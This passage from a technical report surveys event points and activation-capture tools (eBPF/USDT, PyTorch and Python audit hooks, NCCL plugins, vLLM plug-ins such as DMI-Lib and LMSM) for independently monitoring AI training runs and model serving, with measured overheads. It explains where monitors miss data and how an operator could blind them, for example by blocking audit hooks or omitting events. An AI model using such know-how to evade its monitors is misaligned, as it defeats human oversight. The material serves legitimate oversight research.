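| System call | 0.14 µs | 0.014% | 1.4% |
| Breakpoint, one-byte NOP | 0.32 µs | 0.032% | 3.2% |
| Breakpoint, five-byte NOP on an older kernel | 0.89 µs | 0.089% | 8.9% |
| Hook that takes 2 µs in total | 2 µs | 0.2% | 20% |

The first three figures come from Olsa's benchmark, which triggers an event in a loop and counts how often it can do so. A useful hook also has to copy arguments and send them somewhere. Polar Signals puts the typical time for an attached event at a few microseconds, though this is a rough estimate, not a measurement. If it is right, the work done in the hook affects the total time more than the choice between a breakpoint and a system call.

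Either method has low enough overhead for an evaluator checking whether the safety classifier ran on every request. The engine needs to emit an event when it admits a request, another when it finishes the request, and perhaps one per decode step that lists the requests in the batch. That is likely to be around ten events per step, which would add 0.2% overhead even with the slow hook. Overhead becomes a serious objection only when a monitor follows individual tensor operations.

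The formula can overstate the slowdown. Host code often runs ahead of the GPU, and time spent on events does not delay the step if the host would otherwise have been waiting. Events on different threads can also overlap.

The formula can also understate the slowdown. In tests of ProfInfer, the hooks used only 0.41% to 0.70% of processor time, but decoding slowed by 1.7% to 4.0%, about four to six times as much. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to passing and logging messages, which compete for memory access with a decode stage that already depends heavily on it. An operator and a monitor who need to agree on a limit should measure the service's speed with monitoring attached and detached, and use the formula only for a first estimate.

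Developers can reduce n by combining events. Polar Signals suggests that a memory profiler could report once for every megabyte a program allocates, instead of once per allocation. A serving engine could report a single total for all the tensor operations in a step, but the monitor would then depend on the engine to add them up correctly. Combining requests is not worth that dependence, because the saving is small and the request count is itself the evidence.

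### Data on the GPU

The main limitation of these event points is the data they can expose, rather than their overhead. An eBPF program attached to the host code runs on the host's processor and can read the host's memory, but the activations and weights are normally in the GPU's memory. When the host submits a matrix multiplication, the arguments include the addresses of the tensors, but the eBPF program cannot use those addresses to read GPU memory. The monitor can learn that a multiplication of a certain size was submitted and where its inputs were, but not their values.

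ProfInfer could read the identifiers of the chosen experts because that part of the model was running on the CPU, where the tensor was in ordinary memory. On a GPU, the same pointer would refer to memory that the eBPF program could not read. Timing was also harder on a GPU. With one type, llama.cpp queued the operations and the GPU ran them later, so Zou and colleagues had to turn on the GPU software's own profiler to measure how long each one took.

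Some important values reach the host in normal operation. The engine needs each generated token's identifier to turn it into text, so an event point can report the identifier with little overhead. However, a monitor that receives every token can reconstruct the whole reply. For other values, developers have to add code that copies them from the GPU before the event point. If an activation probe runs on the GPU, its score for a request is a single number of a few bytes, far less to copy than the activations themselves.

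## Event points that frameworks and runtimes already have

PyTorch, Python and Nvidia's GPU software already contain event points. Most of them are designed for performance engineers, so they report function calls, memory use and tensor operations, not training steps or checkpoints. The closest precedent for oversight is Python's audit events, which its developers added for security monitoring.

### Static event points in PyTorch

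PyTorch, an open-source framework that many AI developers use to train and run models, has its own version of the USDT macro, called TORCH_SDT. According to PyTorch's *static_tracepoint_elfx86.h*, it works like the standard macro but accepts at most nine arguments. TORCH_SDT uses the one-byte NOP, so events reach the kernel through a breakpoint even where Linux offers the faster system call.

PyTorch's GPU memory management code has two of these event points, `malloc` and `free`. `malloc` reports the size of each requested block and which GPU it is on, and `free` reports the address of each released block. A monitor could use them to track a job's GPU memory use, which might give a rough idea of the model's size. Neither event identifies a model, a training step or a request.

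The `malloc` event originally fired before PyTorch had allocated the block, so the address it reported was empty. A monitor could not match a `free` event to the earlier allocation, and every block appeared to be still in use. The developers who added the event points had written that the change needed no testing because it didn't alter the program's logic. PyTorch's *Fix instrumentation of malloc/free SDTs for CUDACachingAllocator* moved the event to just before the function returns. Its developers tested the fix on a script that leaks memory and compared the results with those from a dynamic instrumentation tool. An outside monitor could check other static event points in the same way.

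Some machines have neither event point. In PyTorch 2.6.0, the macro produces code only on x86 processors, according to PyTorch's *static_tracepoint.h*, so servers with ARM hosts have no TORCH_SDT event points. Whoever compiles PyTorch for x86 can also remove them with one setting.

USDT itself works on ARM. PyPI's *pyusdt*, a small package that adds USDT event points to Python programs, is available for both kinds of processor. PyTorch's developers could therefore lift the restriction, and may have done so in a later release. Debian's *pytorch* lists version 2.6.0 for the Linux distribution's stable edition and 2.12.1 for its testing edition, so a monitor should check which release the operator uses.

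### Hooks on tensor operations

Each tensor operation normally passes through PyTorch's dispatcher, which chooses the right code for the hardware. The dispatcher wraps every operation in an event point called RecordFunction. PyTorch's profiler uses this event point to record when each operation starts and ends.

Engineers can attach their own hooks with `addGlobalCallback`. PyTorch's *Features for large-scale deployments* (2026) describes using it for permanent measurements, for example across all of a company's machines. The hook receives the operation's name and, on request, its inputs. Passing the inputs adds relatively high overhead, so engineers have to turn it on explicitly. They can also set a sampling rate. The documentation's example runs the hook on a random 1% of operations, which is enough to estimate averages but not to show that a classifier ran on every request.

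The hook can also read labels set elsewhere in the program, such as a model's identifier, which PyTorch carries through the forward and backward passes. These labels could help overseers tell whether a model is answering a customer or taking a safety test, since a matrix multiplication looks much the same in both cases. However, overseers would be relying on the operator's code to supply the correct labels.

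This hook is more powerful than an eBPF program in one respect, because it runs inside the PyTorch process and receives the tensors themselves, so it can have PyTorch copy their values from the GPU. PyTorch's developers also built an observer that writes every operation to a file, along with its inputs and outputs, for studying performance and the dependencies between operations.

But the hook has to be part of the program. PyTorch's instructions are written for organisations that compile PyTorch themselves or can link extra code into it. Engineers can safely add a hook only while no tensor operation is running, so they normally do it as the program starts. An outside monitor therefore needs the operator's engineers to install the hook, and cannot attach this way to a training run already under way.

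The dispatcher also misses some operations. Developers can leave its hooks out when they compile PyTorch, and PyTorch's *Add OperatorHandle overload to the RecordFunction::before() method* mentions a build without them. An operation may pass through the dispatcher more than once, for example to record information for the backward pass and then to do the arithmetic. An older version of the dispatcher reports only the first call. This avoids counting the operation twice, but code that enters directly at the later stage produces no event.

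Serving engines create a larger gap. They often include handwritten GPU programs to save time, and they may launch these without going through the dispatcher. AMD's *Tensor shape metadata in PyTorch profiler traces in TraceLens* explains that a PyTorch trace has tensor dimensions for operations that pass through the dispatcher, including custom operations registered with PyTorch. Replaying a CUDA graph also skips the dispatcher. An engineer who notices a missing operation can check the source code for the reason, but an outside monitor may not know that anything is missing.

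PyTorch has a much simpler facility called API usage logging. At several important places in the code, it passes a short name to a hook the first time a process gets there. The name `python.import`, for example, means the process has loaded PyTorch. Because each event fires only once per process, the overhead is close to zero, but the events don't show how often something happened. Such an event in the optimiser would still show that a process meant only for serving a model had also prepared to train one.

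Engineers can also start PyTorch's profiler from outside the process. PyTorch's *Add an option initialize kineto profiler on start up* describes a separate program, dynolog, that requests a trace from a running job, and says that Meta had used it on a research cluster. This is closer to what an independent monitor needs, because requesting a trace does not require changing the training code. However, the job must have started with a particular environment variable set, and the trace covers only the requested period.

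### Function events in Python

The USDT event points in CPython are easier to use from outside the program. Polar Signals shows a one-line command for bpftrace, a common tracing tool, that prints a message each time Python starts or finishes reclaiming memory. bpftrace finds the event points in the program file and builds the eBPF programs itself. The command needs administrator rights but no change to the Python program.

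Malcolm and Langa note that the events for a function beginning and returning fire only for functions written in Python. A tracer using these events could therefore record a training script's call to one of PyTorch's Python functions, but not calls to the C++ functions that prepare the work for the GPU.

Python 3.12 added `sys.monitoring`, an interface for debuggers and profilers. Shannon (2021) proposed it in *PEP 669*, a Python design document, and wrote that existing tools commonly slowed programs by a factor of ten. Under his proposal, a tool selects events, and the interpreter modifies the running code to report only those. He expected negligible overhead when no events were active, and far less than before when a tool used a small set. Tracing every line of code would still be slow, because the hooks themselves take up most of the time.

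Tools can remove these hooks at any time, which suits a debugger but not a permanent monitor. pyusdt connects `sys.monitoring` to USDT so that outside tracers can use it. It checks the attachment counter every 100 ms and turns on the events only if a tracer has attached. At 10 ms per decode step, a tracer could miss the first ten steps after it attaches to a running service.

### Python's audit hooks

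Python 3.8 added audit hooks, which address a problem much closer to independent oversight. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed them because security tools outside a Python program often lacked context, and programs could bypass them. A network monitor might report that something had begun listening on port 5678, but not which process it was or what had led up to it. An administrator monitoring curl, a standard tool for downloading files, might miss the same download if a script used Python's own function.

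AI systems have both problems. An operating system can report that a process wrote a 140 GB file, but not that the file is the checkpoint from step 20,000. A monitor attached to a lab's standard serving engine would miss a request that a researcher sent to the model through a separate script.

Dower solved this by raising events from inside Python. When a program imports a module, compiles code, opens a file or connects to another machine, the interpreter passes the event's name and arguments to every audit hook. Other software can raise its own events by calling `sys.audit`, so a training framework could use the same mechanism without changes to Python.

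Python code cannot remove or replace an audit hook through the interface once it has been added. Each event name should also have a fixed set of arguments, which Dower treats as a public interface. Developers may change these arguments only between feature releases and must update the documentation when they do. This rule could let an outside monitor keep working through routine updates without anyone having to study the source code each time. CPython's USDT event points have no such rule.

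Dower also wanted programs to call the audit function unconditionally. He rejected putting it in its own module, because an attacker could add one line to a file that Python reads at startup and so replace the module with one that does nothing. The function went into `sys` instead, a core module that is much harder to replace without breaking the program. Framework developers who add oversight events should probably put them in a core module too, because an optional monitoring package is easy to leave out.

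Adding audit events to Python slowed it very little when no hook was attached. The vast majority of programs in Python's standard benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before. Dower did not measure the overhead with hooks attached, reasoning that anyone who adds one has chosen to give up some speed. These results support including audit events in every copy of a framework, but an operator can't use them to estimate how much permanent monitoring would slow a system down.

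An audit hook can stop an operation by raising an error, but Dower did not present the system as a sandbox for running untrusted code. Past attempts to build a sandbox inside Python had failed because ordinary programs need the same functions that an attacker would use. He considered detection more important than early prevention, since blocking one method tends to push attackers towards another that is harder to detect. That reasoning also suits an independent monitor, which will often have no authority to stop a training run.

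PEP 578 also added a separate hook for opening code files. Operating systems can check a compiled program before running it, but they treat a Python script as ordinary data. The hook receives the path of each code file and can refuse to load it. A monitor could use this to compare an operator's training code with the version that evaluators reviewed. The hook does not cover code that a program builds as text while it runs, so the monitor would also need the audit events for compiling and executing code.

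### When the owner is the one being watched

Dower designed audit hooks to help administrators catch intruders on their own machines. When an independent monitor uses the hooks to watch an administrator's employer, some of the protections work against the monitor.

Adding an audit hook is itself an audit event, so an existing hook can block a new one. *PEP 551* (Dower, 2017), an accompanying guide that is now withdrawn, recommended that administrators install a hook in C before the interpreter starts and have it block all later ones. This stops an intruder from adding hooks, but an operator could do the same to shut out a monitor. The operator could also run a different Python implementation, since PEP 578 allows other implementations to provide an audit function that does nothing. A program can call that function without error and produce no events.

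USDT partly gets around this. CPython has a USDT event point that fires when a program calls the audit function, and an outside tracer can attach to it through the kernel. An audit hook cannot refuse the tracer, because the tracer does not add an audit hook. As Malcolm and Langa describe it, the tracer receives the event's name as text but its arguments only as a pointer to a Python object. To read the arguments, the tracer has to follow the memory layout of the Python version in use. The operator must also have compiled Python with its USDT event points, and the tracer still needs administrator rights.

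Some of the advice in PEP 551 applies equally well to an independent monitor. Dower recommended copying logs off the machine as soon as possible, before an attacker could erase them. He also recommended recording as many events as possible, because investigators often recognise which ones matter only after they have discovered an attack. But recording so many events conflicts with the need to limit disclosure, since audit events can contain file paths, web addresses and source code. An outside monitor would have to agree in advance on a shorter list of events, and accept that the list might leave out something that later proves important.

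### The GPU and the links between GPUs

Events from Python and the dispatcher record the work the host submitted to the GPU, while CUPTI, Nvidia's interface for profiling tools, can report what the GPU did. PyTorch's profiler uses CUPTI through the Kineto library. According to PyTorch's *Add execution_trace_observer as an optional argument to profiler*, Kineto traces record GPU operations with their start and end times, while PyTorch's execution traces record operations on the host and how they depend on one another. Combining the two kinds of trace would let a monitor check whether the work the host submitted ran.

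CUPTI can also read the GPU's hardware counters. Yotta Labs (2026) describes an experimental PyTorch profiler setting, available since April 2022, that records how much data each GPU program read and wrote, and how many instructions it ran on the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic. A companion tool matches these figures to the PyTorch operations that launched each program. A monitor might use the counts to check an operator's claim about how much computation a training run needed. The check would depend less on the operator's labels, although the operator would still control the machine that collected the counts.

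Timing every GPU operation can slow a workload considerably. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.profiler*, from an older release, estimates that GPU timing adds about 4 microseconds to each tensor operation. At that rate, a 10 ms decode step with 1,000 operations would take 4 ms longer, or 40%, if the host has no time to spare. CUPTI uses a different timing method, so the estimate may not apply to it, but it is a reason not to assume that GPU events add as little overhead as host events. Hardware counters can add even more, because the GPU may have to run the same program several times to collect them all.

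NCCL, Nvidia's communications library, handles most of the data that Nvidia GPUs exchange during training. Its profiler plugin interface lets engineers supply their own library, which NCCL loads when it starts. NCCL then calls functions in that library when an exchange starts and ends, and can report the type of exchange and the amount of data. A training step usually involves far fewer exchanges than tensor operations, so tracking exchanges should take less time, but the overhead depends on the plugin and how much detail it records.

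These events could help a monitor recognise training. Gradient exchanges happen at regular intervals, and their total volume is related to the size of the model. Serving a large model can also require heavy traffic between GPUs, but that traffic doesn't include gradients. The pattern might therefore reveal a training job that an operator had described as serving. However, developers built the interface to find slow links, and nobody has tested it for detecting training. As with PyTorch's hooks, the operator's engineers decide whether to load the plugin.

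### An illustrative schema for a training run

PyTorch supplies the components of a training run, but developers usually write the training loop themselves. The step number and the purpose of each evaluation are therefore in the operator's own code, and the general event points in lower software layers do not report them. The following schema illustrates what a training loop could report and is not an existing standard.

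| Event | Information it would carry | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Step finished | Run identifier, step number, number of tokens, loss | Only if engineers add a marker for PyTorch's profiler |
| Data shard opened | Run identifier, step number, shard's name and hash | Partly: a Python audit event gives the path if Python code opens the file |
| Gradients exchanged | Run identifier, step number, number of GPUs, volume of data | Partly: NCCL's plugin interface reports exchanges but not the training step |
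| Optimiser update | Run identifier, step number, learning rate, hash of the weights | Partly: PyTorch's built-in optimisers mark each update for the profiler, without a step number or hash |
| Checkpoint written | Run identifier, step number, file's name, size and hash | Partly: a Python audit event gives the path, but not if C++ code opens the file |
| Evaluation run | Checkpoint's hash, evaluation's name and version, score | None for the evaluation itself; engineers could label its tensor operations |

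Developers divide a large set of training data into many files, called shards. The hashes would let a monitor connect events from different stages. For example, the hash in an evaluation event should match the hash of a checkpoint that the same run saved earlier.

A framework written in Python could report these events through the existing audit function. For a checkpoint, the call might look like this:

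```
sys.audit("trainer.checkpoint_written", run_id, step, file_name, size, sha256)
```

Dower advises that an event's arguments should ideally be data the program already has, but the framework would have to compute the hash. It would have to do so every time, because Python does not tell programs whether anyone has added an audit hook. In the earlier example, hashing a 140 GB checkpoint took 70 seconds. If the run saved a checkpoint every hour and training waited for the hash, hashing would take about 2% of the run's time. The framework could avoid most of that delay by computing the hash in the background and reporting the event when the hash was ready. Hashing the weights after every update would take far more work, so a monitor might request it only at intervals.

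An operator could hide part of a run by leaving events out of its own training loop, but doing this consistently at every layer would be harder. In PEP 551, Dower suggests looking for events that normally occur together. Importing a Python module usually produces a compilation event, so a log with imports but no compilation deserves investigation. Similarly, if a run exchanges gradients once per update, and the training loop reports 10,000 updates while the NCCL plugin records 12,000 exchanges, the operator would need to explain the extra 2,000. The comparison is stronger if different parties control the two sources, but with today's interfaces the operator's engineers would install both.

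## Capturing activations inside serving software

PyTorch's dispatcher hooks can receive tensors, but researchers who want activations usually attach hooks to modules, the building blocks of a PyTorch model. Module hooks work well in research scripts, but in a production serving engine they either stop firing or slow the engine to less than half its normal speed. In 2026 several teams published alternatives for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. One of these, DMI-Lib, comes close to a static event point for activations. The teams built their tools for research or for an operator's own safety checks, so an independent monitor would have to adapt them.

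### Why module hooks fail in production

A PyTorch model consists of modules inside other modules. Each layer is a module. It contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) module, which processes each token separately. One line attaches a hook to layer 20:

```
model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(save_output)
```

PyTorch then calls the Python function `save_output` each time the layer finishes, and passes it the layer's input and output. The function typically copies the output to the host's memory.

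The hook can reach only a module's inputs and outputs. If code inside the module multiplies two tensors and uses the product on the next line, no module hook can copy that product. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, also point out that a Python hook interrupts the forward pass to run code on the host. Serving engines normally compile the model to use as little Python as possible. A Python hook pushes them back towards eager execution, in which the host submits tensor operations one at a time.

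CUDA graphs cause a worse problem, because module hooks, like other event points in host code, do not run when the GPU replays a graph. According to *CoRun* (2026), a paper on making model outputs reproducible, engines commonly use eager execution for prefill because prompt lengths vary too much to record a graph for each prompt. If such an engine uses graphs to generate replies, a module hook could capture activations for every prompt and miss those for every reply. A monitor that checked only whether some activations had arrived for each request would not detect the gap.

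Engineers can keep the hooks working by turning the graphs off, but this slows the engine considerably. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran a safety check in vLLM through a Python hook, which required eager execution. Throughput on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell to between 35% and 49% of normal. An operator would then need two to three times as many GPUs to serve the same traffic.

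Some values are out of reach even in eager execution. In attention, the model compares a token's query vector q with the key vector k of each token up to that point:

attention = softmax(q·k / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the comparisons into shares that add up to 1. A prompt of 8,000 tokens has about 32 million of these scores for each attention head, and a model can have hundreds of heads. Modern engines therefore use fused attention programs such as FlashAttention. These programs compute the scores in small blocks inside the GPU's fastest memory and discard them immediately after use, so the scores never exist as a tensor that a hook could copy.

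This affects oversight because some detectors depend on attention. Attention Tracker, for example, looks for prompt injection (instructions planted in text the model reads) by measuring how much attention certain heads pay to the original instructions. IBM's plug-in, vLLM Hook, supports it by saving queries and keys and recalculating the attention scores afterwards. Ko and colleagues' sample configuration for an IBM model lists 41 heads and needs only the last token's query. For an 8,000-token prompt, that means 8,000 scores per head instead of 32 million.

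A hook can also fire on time and record the wrong numbers. Many activation probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

vLLM keeps the total and the latest addition as two separate tensors, according to *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering models through their activations, so a hook has to add them together. If it copied only one, an activation probe would still return a score, but from numbers unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues allow capture at the end of a layer only in models where they have confirmed that the result matches Hugging Face's Transformers library, and so far that means only Gemma 3. An independent monitor could make the same check by running a few prompts through a reference copy of the model and comparing the activations.

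### vLLM's built-in extraction

vLLM gained its own way to save activations in version 0.18, in March 2026. Its developers wanted it for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. Some draft models take the main model's activations as input, so training one requires a large collection of them.

The amount of data shaped the design. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, gives the example of a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and four layers of Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers of two bytes each:

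8,192 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 268 MB

That is too much to return with the model's answer. Even holding it briefly in GPU memory is difficult when many requests are running at once.

The developers reused two existing parts of vLLM. The engine could already pass activations to a draft model, so they added a dummy draft model that doesn't predict tokens. Its dummy attention layer writes the activations to its own space in the KV cache, the memory where the engine keeps the keys and values computed for earlier tokens. A KV connector, vLLM's interface for moving cached data elsewhere, then saves the activations to a file named after the request.

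Because the activations are in the cache, vLLM's normal memory management keeps them with the right tokens. They also remain available when two prompts begin with the same text. In that case, the engine reuses its earlier work on the shared part, so a module hook would capture nothing for those tokens.

The first version saved activations only for the prompt, and the engine had to wait while they were written to disk. vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, describes an option to save activations for the reply as well, and a pool of threads that write in the background. According to the documentation, engineers must turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts across several steps, although Schmitt-Ulms had expected the design to support it.

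The main weakness for oversight is that the option to include the reply is off by default and set separately for each request, so a monitor would have to make sure that the operator's software always turned it on. vLLM can also let the sender of a request choose where to save the file, but the documentation warns that this allows writing anywhere on the server, so an operator has good reason to leave that setting off.

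The built-in feature also seems to slow prefill substantially. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a comparison by the team behind DMI-Lib, tested both on Qwen3-4B with one Nvidia A100 GPU. With 32 prompts in a batch, vLLM's feature reduced prefill throughput by 41.7% and DMI-Lib reduced it by 2.7%. With one prompt, the reductions were 20.4% and 14.0%, respectively. None of these figures includes the time to write to permanent storage. Schmitt-Ulms describes the original connector as a simple example, not yet optimised, so later versions may be faster.

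### Two plug-ins for vLLM

vLLM Hook takes a configuration file that lists which activations to capture. A component called a worker captures them during the forward pass, and an optional analyser turns them into a score. The original version, v0, used module hooks, and Yu and colleagues found it unusable even with one request per second. Users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without it, or 10 to 15 times as long. Each later token took 5 to 8 times as long. Every hook copied data to the host while the GPU waited, and the engine could not replay its CUDA graphs.

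Those figures do not apply to the current version, v1, which Ko and colleagues released in November 2026. By default, v1 captures activations inside the CUDA graphs and writes them to fixed areas of memory. Module hooks remain an option for eager execution. Ko and colleagues report "only a small decoding overhead" but give no figure, so an operator would have to measure it.

IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the notes that accompany the code, compares v0 of the plug-in with vLLM's built-in extraction. The developers found the plug-in significantly faster when a monitor needs only the last token of the prompt, and its delay did not grow with the prompt's length. That would suit Attention Tracker, but not the activation probes that Google DeepMind tested on Gemini, which combine scores from every token.

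The UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens was written for interpretability research on large open models. Like every capture tool for a serving engine, it has to track which activations belong to which request. Suppose one step processes a 300-token prompt and one new token for each of two other requests. The activations at a given layer then form a single tensor of 302 rows, which doesn't show where one request ends and the next begins. vLLM-Lens reads the boundaries and request identifiers from vLLM's own records and uses them to split the tensor. The boundaries can change at the next step, as some requests finish and others join.

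Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced a record-keeping error into LMSM, their system that uses activations to decide whether to refuse a reply. They made it store records by batch position and not clear them when a new request took over a position. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions, and the engine released 878 replies that the correct version had refused. Ordinary batching triggered these failures without any attack. In an independent monitor, the same error could attach one user's warning to another user's conversation.

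In its developers' test, vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than plain vLLM when generating 1,000 replies from OPT-30B, an older open model, and capturing one layer's activations for every token. Although vLLM-Lens uses PyTorch hooks, this slowdown is much smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues measured for a Python hook. Part of the reason may be that OPT-30B is over seven times the size of Qwen3-4B and spends more of each step on arithmetic, so slower submission of work to the GPU adds proportionally less delay.

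They also ran it on far larger models than those used with the other tools here. With Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, it ran three activation probes for lying on 371 samples in under four and a half minutes, using four machines with four H100 GPUs each. That run had no comparison without capture, so it shows that capture works at this scale but not how much it slows the model.

### HookPoint and the path to the monitor

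DMI-Lib, short for Deep Model Inspector, comes from the University of Maryland. Its event point is called HookPoint, a module that returns its input unchanged. Developers write one line to create a HookPoint and another to place it in the model's code:

```
x = self.up_proj(x)
x = self.hook_mlp(x)    # copies x and returns it unchanged
x = self.act(x)
```

A HookPoint can go between any two lines of PyTorch code, not only at the start or end of an existing module. When the model runs, the HookPoint calls a native operation instead of a Python function, and that operation launches a small GPU program. DMI-Lib installs its HookPoints before vLLM records the CUDA graphs, so each graph contains the copying step and repeats it on every replay.

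The GPU program copies the tensor into the payload ring, a reserved block of GPU memory that DMI-Lib fills from start to end before returning to the start. Copying is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model continues with the original tensor. When the copy is complete, the GPU writes a 64-byte descriptor to a second ring, in memory that the host can read with little overhead. The descriptor gives the copy's position and length and marks it as ready.

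A thread on the host watches for new descriptors. Once enough have accumulated or a time limit has passed, it transfers a batch of copies to the host while the GPU works on the next tensor operations. Yu and colleagues call this draining the ring. Other threads then free the space, divide the activations by request and send them to a database.

The GPU does not record which request an activation belongs to. Before each step, the host prepares a list of labels with the request identifiers, token positions and tensor shapes. It can do this because the engine has already determined which HookPoints will run and for which requests. DMI-Lib then matches the labels to the copied activations in order. This avoids delaying the GPU, but the labels come entirely from the operator's engine.

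When a model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU has its own pair of rings and labels its records with its position in the arrangement. If the GPUs split the work within a layer, each may hold only part of a tensor, so a monitor needs the records from all of them to reassemble it. vLLM-Lens avoids this by reading only the residual stream, which every GPU in such a group holds in full, so it can take the data from just one.

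Developers write HookPoints into the source code, as they do USDT event points. A HookPoint that is turned off adds no overhead, because DMI-Lib leaves it out of the graph. DMI-Lib's users choose their HookPoints before a run begins, whereas a tracer can attach to a USDT event point while the program is running. Turning on another HookPoint during a run would mean recording the graphs again, and in practice probably restarting the engine. A monitor should therefore agree with the operator beforehand on the full set of HookPoints.

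Restarting is also risky because vLLM caches compiled models to speed up startup, and a copy saved without HookPoints would report no activations. ProjectDMX tells users in its *DMI* documentation to turn this cache off. Zhang and colleagues keep it on in LMSM but include the capture settings in the key vLLM uses to look up a saved model, so vLLM can't load a version without the capture.

### Overhead under normal load

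Yu and colleagues first tested DMI-Lib offline on one H100 GPU, using Hugging Face's library, three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B) and 500 requests drawn from two collections of real conversations. With seven HookPoints per layer, or 224 to 280 per model, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead. In the same test, PyTorch's module hooks added 34.0% to 59.8%, and NNsight, a popular interpretability library, added 54.1% to 71.2%.

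With one HookPoint per layer and two more at the end of the model, DMI-Lib added 1.0% to 3.3% overhead. The best alternative in that test added 20.0% to 42.5% and required rewriting the loop that generates text.

Live serving is a harder test because requests arrive at irregular times and users notice delays. Yu and colleagues used DMI-Lib to capture activations from every layer on vLLM, at rates from 1 to 256 requests per second. Overhead averaged about 6% under moderate load. Up to 16 requests per second, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token on all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time per token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. At higher rates, the GPU can produce activations faster than the connection to the host can carry them, and DMI-Lib then has to slow the model or drop data.

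A further experiment shows that the gain comes mainly from keeping the capture on the GPU. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the full system added 1.36% to the time of a prefill step and 5.05% to that of a decode step. When Yu and colleagues removed the rings and used Python-style hooks instead, the overheads rose to 21.63% and 63.67%. Nearly all of the extra time came from slower computation rather than data movement, because the engine could no longer use its CUDA graphs.

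The payload ring also takes memory that the engine could use for requests. With a 2 GB ring, the largest batch that fit on the GPU in compiled execution fell about 6%, from 124 to 116 requests. For a fully loaded service, this lost capacity might matter as much as the delay.

LMSM provides some independent support for this approach. Zhang and colleagues also put a native copying operation inside the compiled model and kept at least 96.4% of vLLM's normal throughput on models with about 4 billion parameters. On Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they kept 98.6% to 99.4%, because the checking work stays nearly constant while the model's own work grows. The larger tests measured only speed, so they used placeholder values for the activation probes.

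Unlike DMI-Lib, LMSM runs the activation probes on the GPU and sends only their scores to the host. Zhang and colleagues also tried sending the captured activations to the host and running another kind of detector there, which cut throughput to 22% of normal with 128 simultaneous requests. Most of that loss came from making the GPU wait for the host, which DMI-Lib avoids. Scores also reveal much less about a user's conversation than activations do. But a monitor can apply a new probe to past traffic only if it has kept the activations.

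LMSM and DMI-Lib also differ in timing. LMSM holds a reply until the check has finished, so it can refuse harmful answers. DMI-Lib's activations reach the host later, when the engine may already have sent the reply. An independent monitor with no authority to intervene can accept that delay. Other uses need results within a single forward pass. *OrigaMI* (2026), which describes a serving system built around interpretability, gives the example of reading an activation at one layer and using it to change a later layer.

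The table compares the tools. The tests used different models, hardware and amounts of data, so the figures are rough magnitudes and cannot be used to rank the tools.

| Tool | How it captures | What it captures | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in extraction | Dummy draft model writes to the cache | Activations between layers | 20.4% to 41.7% of prefill throughput (ProjectDMX) |
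| vLLM Hook v0 | Module hooks | Activations, queries and keys | 10 to 15 times the delay to the first token (Yu and colleagues) |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Inside the CUDA graph | Activations, queries and keys | "Small", with no figure (Ko and colleagues) |
| vLLM-Lens | Module hooks with per-request records | Residual stream | About 20% for one layer (its developers) |
| DMI-Lib | Native operation in the model | Nearly any tensor except fused attention scores | About 6% in moderate live serving (Yu and colleagues) |
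| LMSM | Native operation in the model | One activation for each set of rules, scored on the GPU | At most 3.6% of throughput (Zhang and colleagues) |

Every team tested its own tool, which it knew best how to tune. For example, ProjectDMX compared its DMI-Lib with vLLM's extraction on the same model and hardware, but DMI-Lib was capturing about 13 times as much data, which makes its advantage more impressive. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* also lists the reply's activations as something only DMI-Lib captures, but vLLM's current option now captures them too. The result most likely to hold up comes from two separate teams, which found that capture inside the compiled model reduces speed by a few per cent, while a Python hook reduces it by a third or more.

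### Small changes in the model's output

Adding a HookPoint can slightly change what the model computes, even though the HookPoint returns its input unchanged. Compilers often fuse several tensor operations into one GPU program, which keeps the intermediate results at high precision and never writes them to memory. A HookPoint between two of these operations needs a tensor to copy, so the GPU has to write the intermediate result to memory, rounded to the model's usual format. For most large models this is bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

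Suppose the intermediate result is 1.003 and the next operation multiplies it by 3. A fused program calculates 3.009 and rounds it to 3.015625, the nearest bf16 value. With a HookPoint between the two operations, the GPU rounds 1.003 to 1 before multiplying, so the result is 3.

Yu and colleagues compared the outputs of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM with and without each kind of HookPoint. In bf16, only HookPoints on the queries and keys changed the output. All other placements, including those on the residual stream, the MLP and the final scores for each token, left every bit the same. In fp32, a 32-bit format, no placement changed the output. This is reassuring for activation probes, since many read the residual stream, but detectors that reconstruct attention need the queries and keys.

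A change this small matters only when two possible next tokens have almost the same score. The model may then choose the other token, and the rest of the reply can diverge. An evaluator who reruns a sample of prompts to check which model the operator is serving could then wrongly conclude that it is a different model. The simplest remedy is to use the same HookPoints in the reference copy, or to leave them permanently in both copies.

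Serving engines already vary in a similar way without monitoring, because the GPU can add numbers in a different order depending on which requests share a batch, and this changes the rounding. When Zhang and colleagues submitted each prompt twice in normal operation, LMSM reached different decisions on the two copies in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which removes this effect but slows the engine, all 5,964 pairs matched. An operator that accepts the ordinary variation would have little reason to reject a HookPoint because of its rounding, though an operator that promises reproducible outputs might.

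### Scale, training and uncooperative operators

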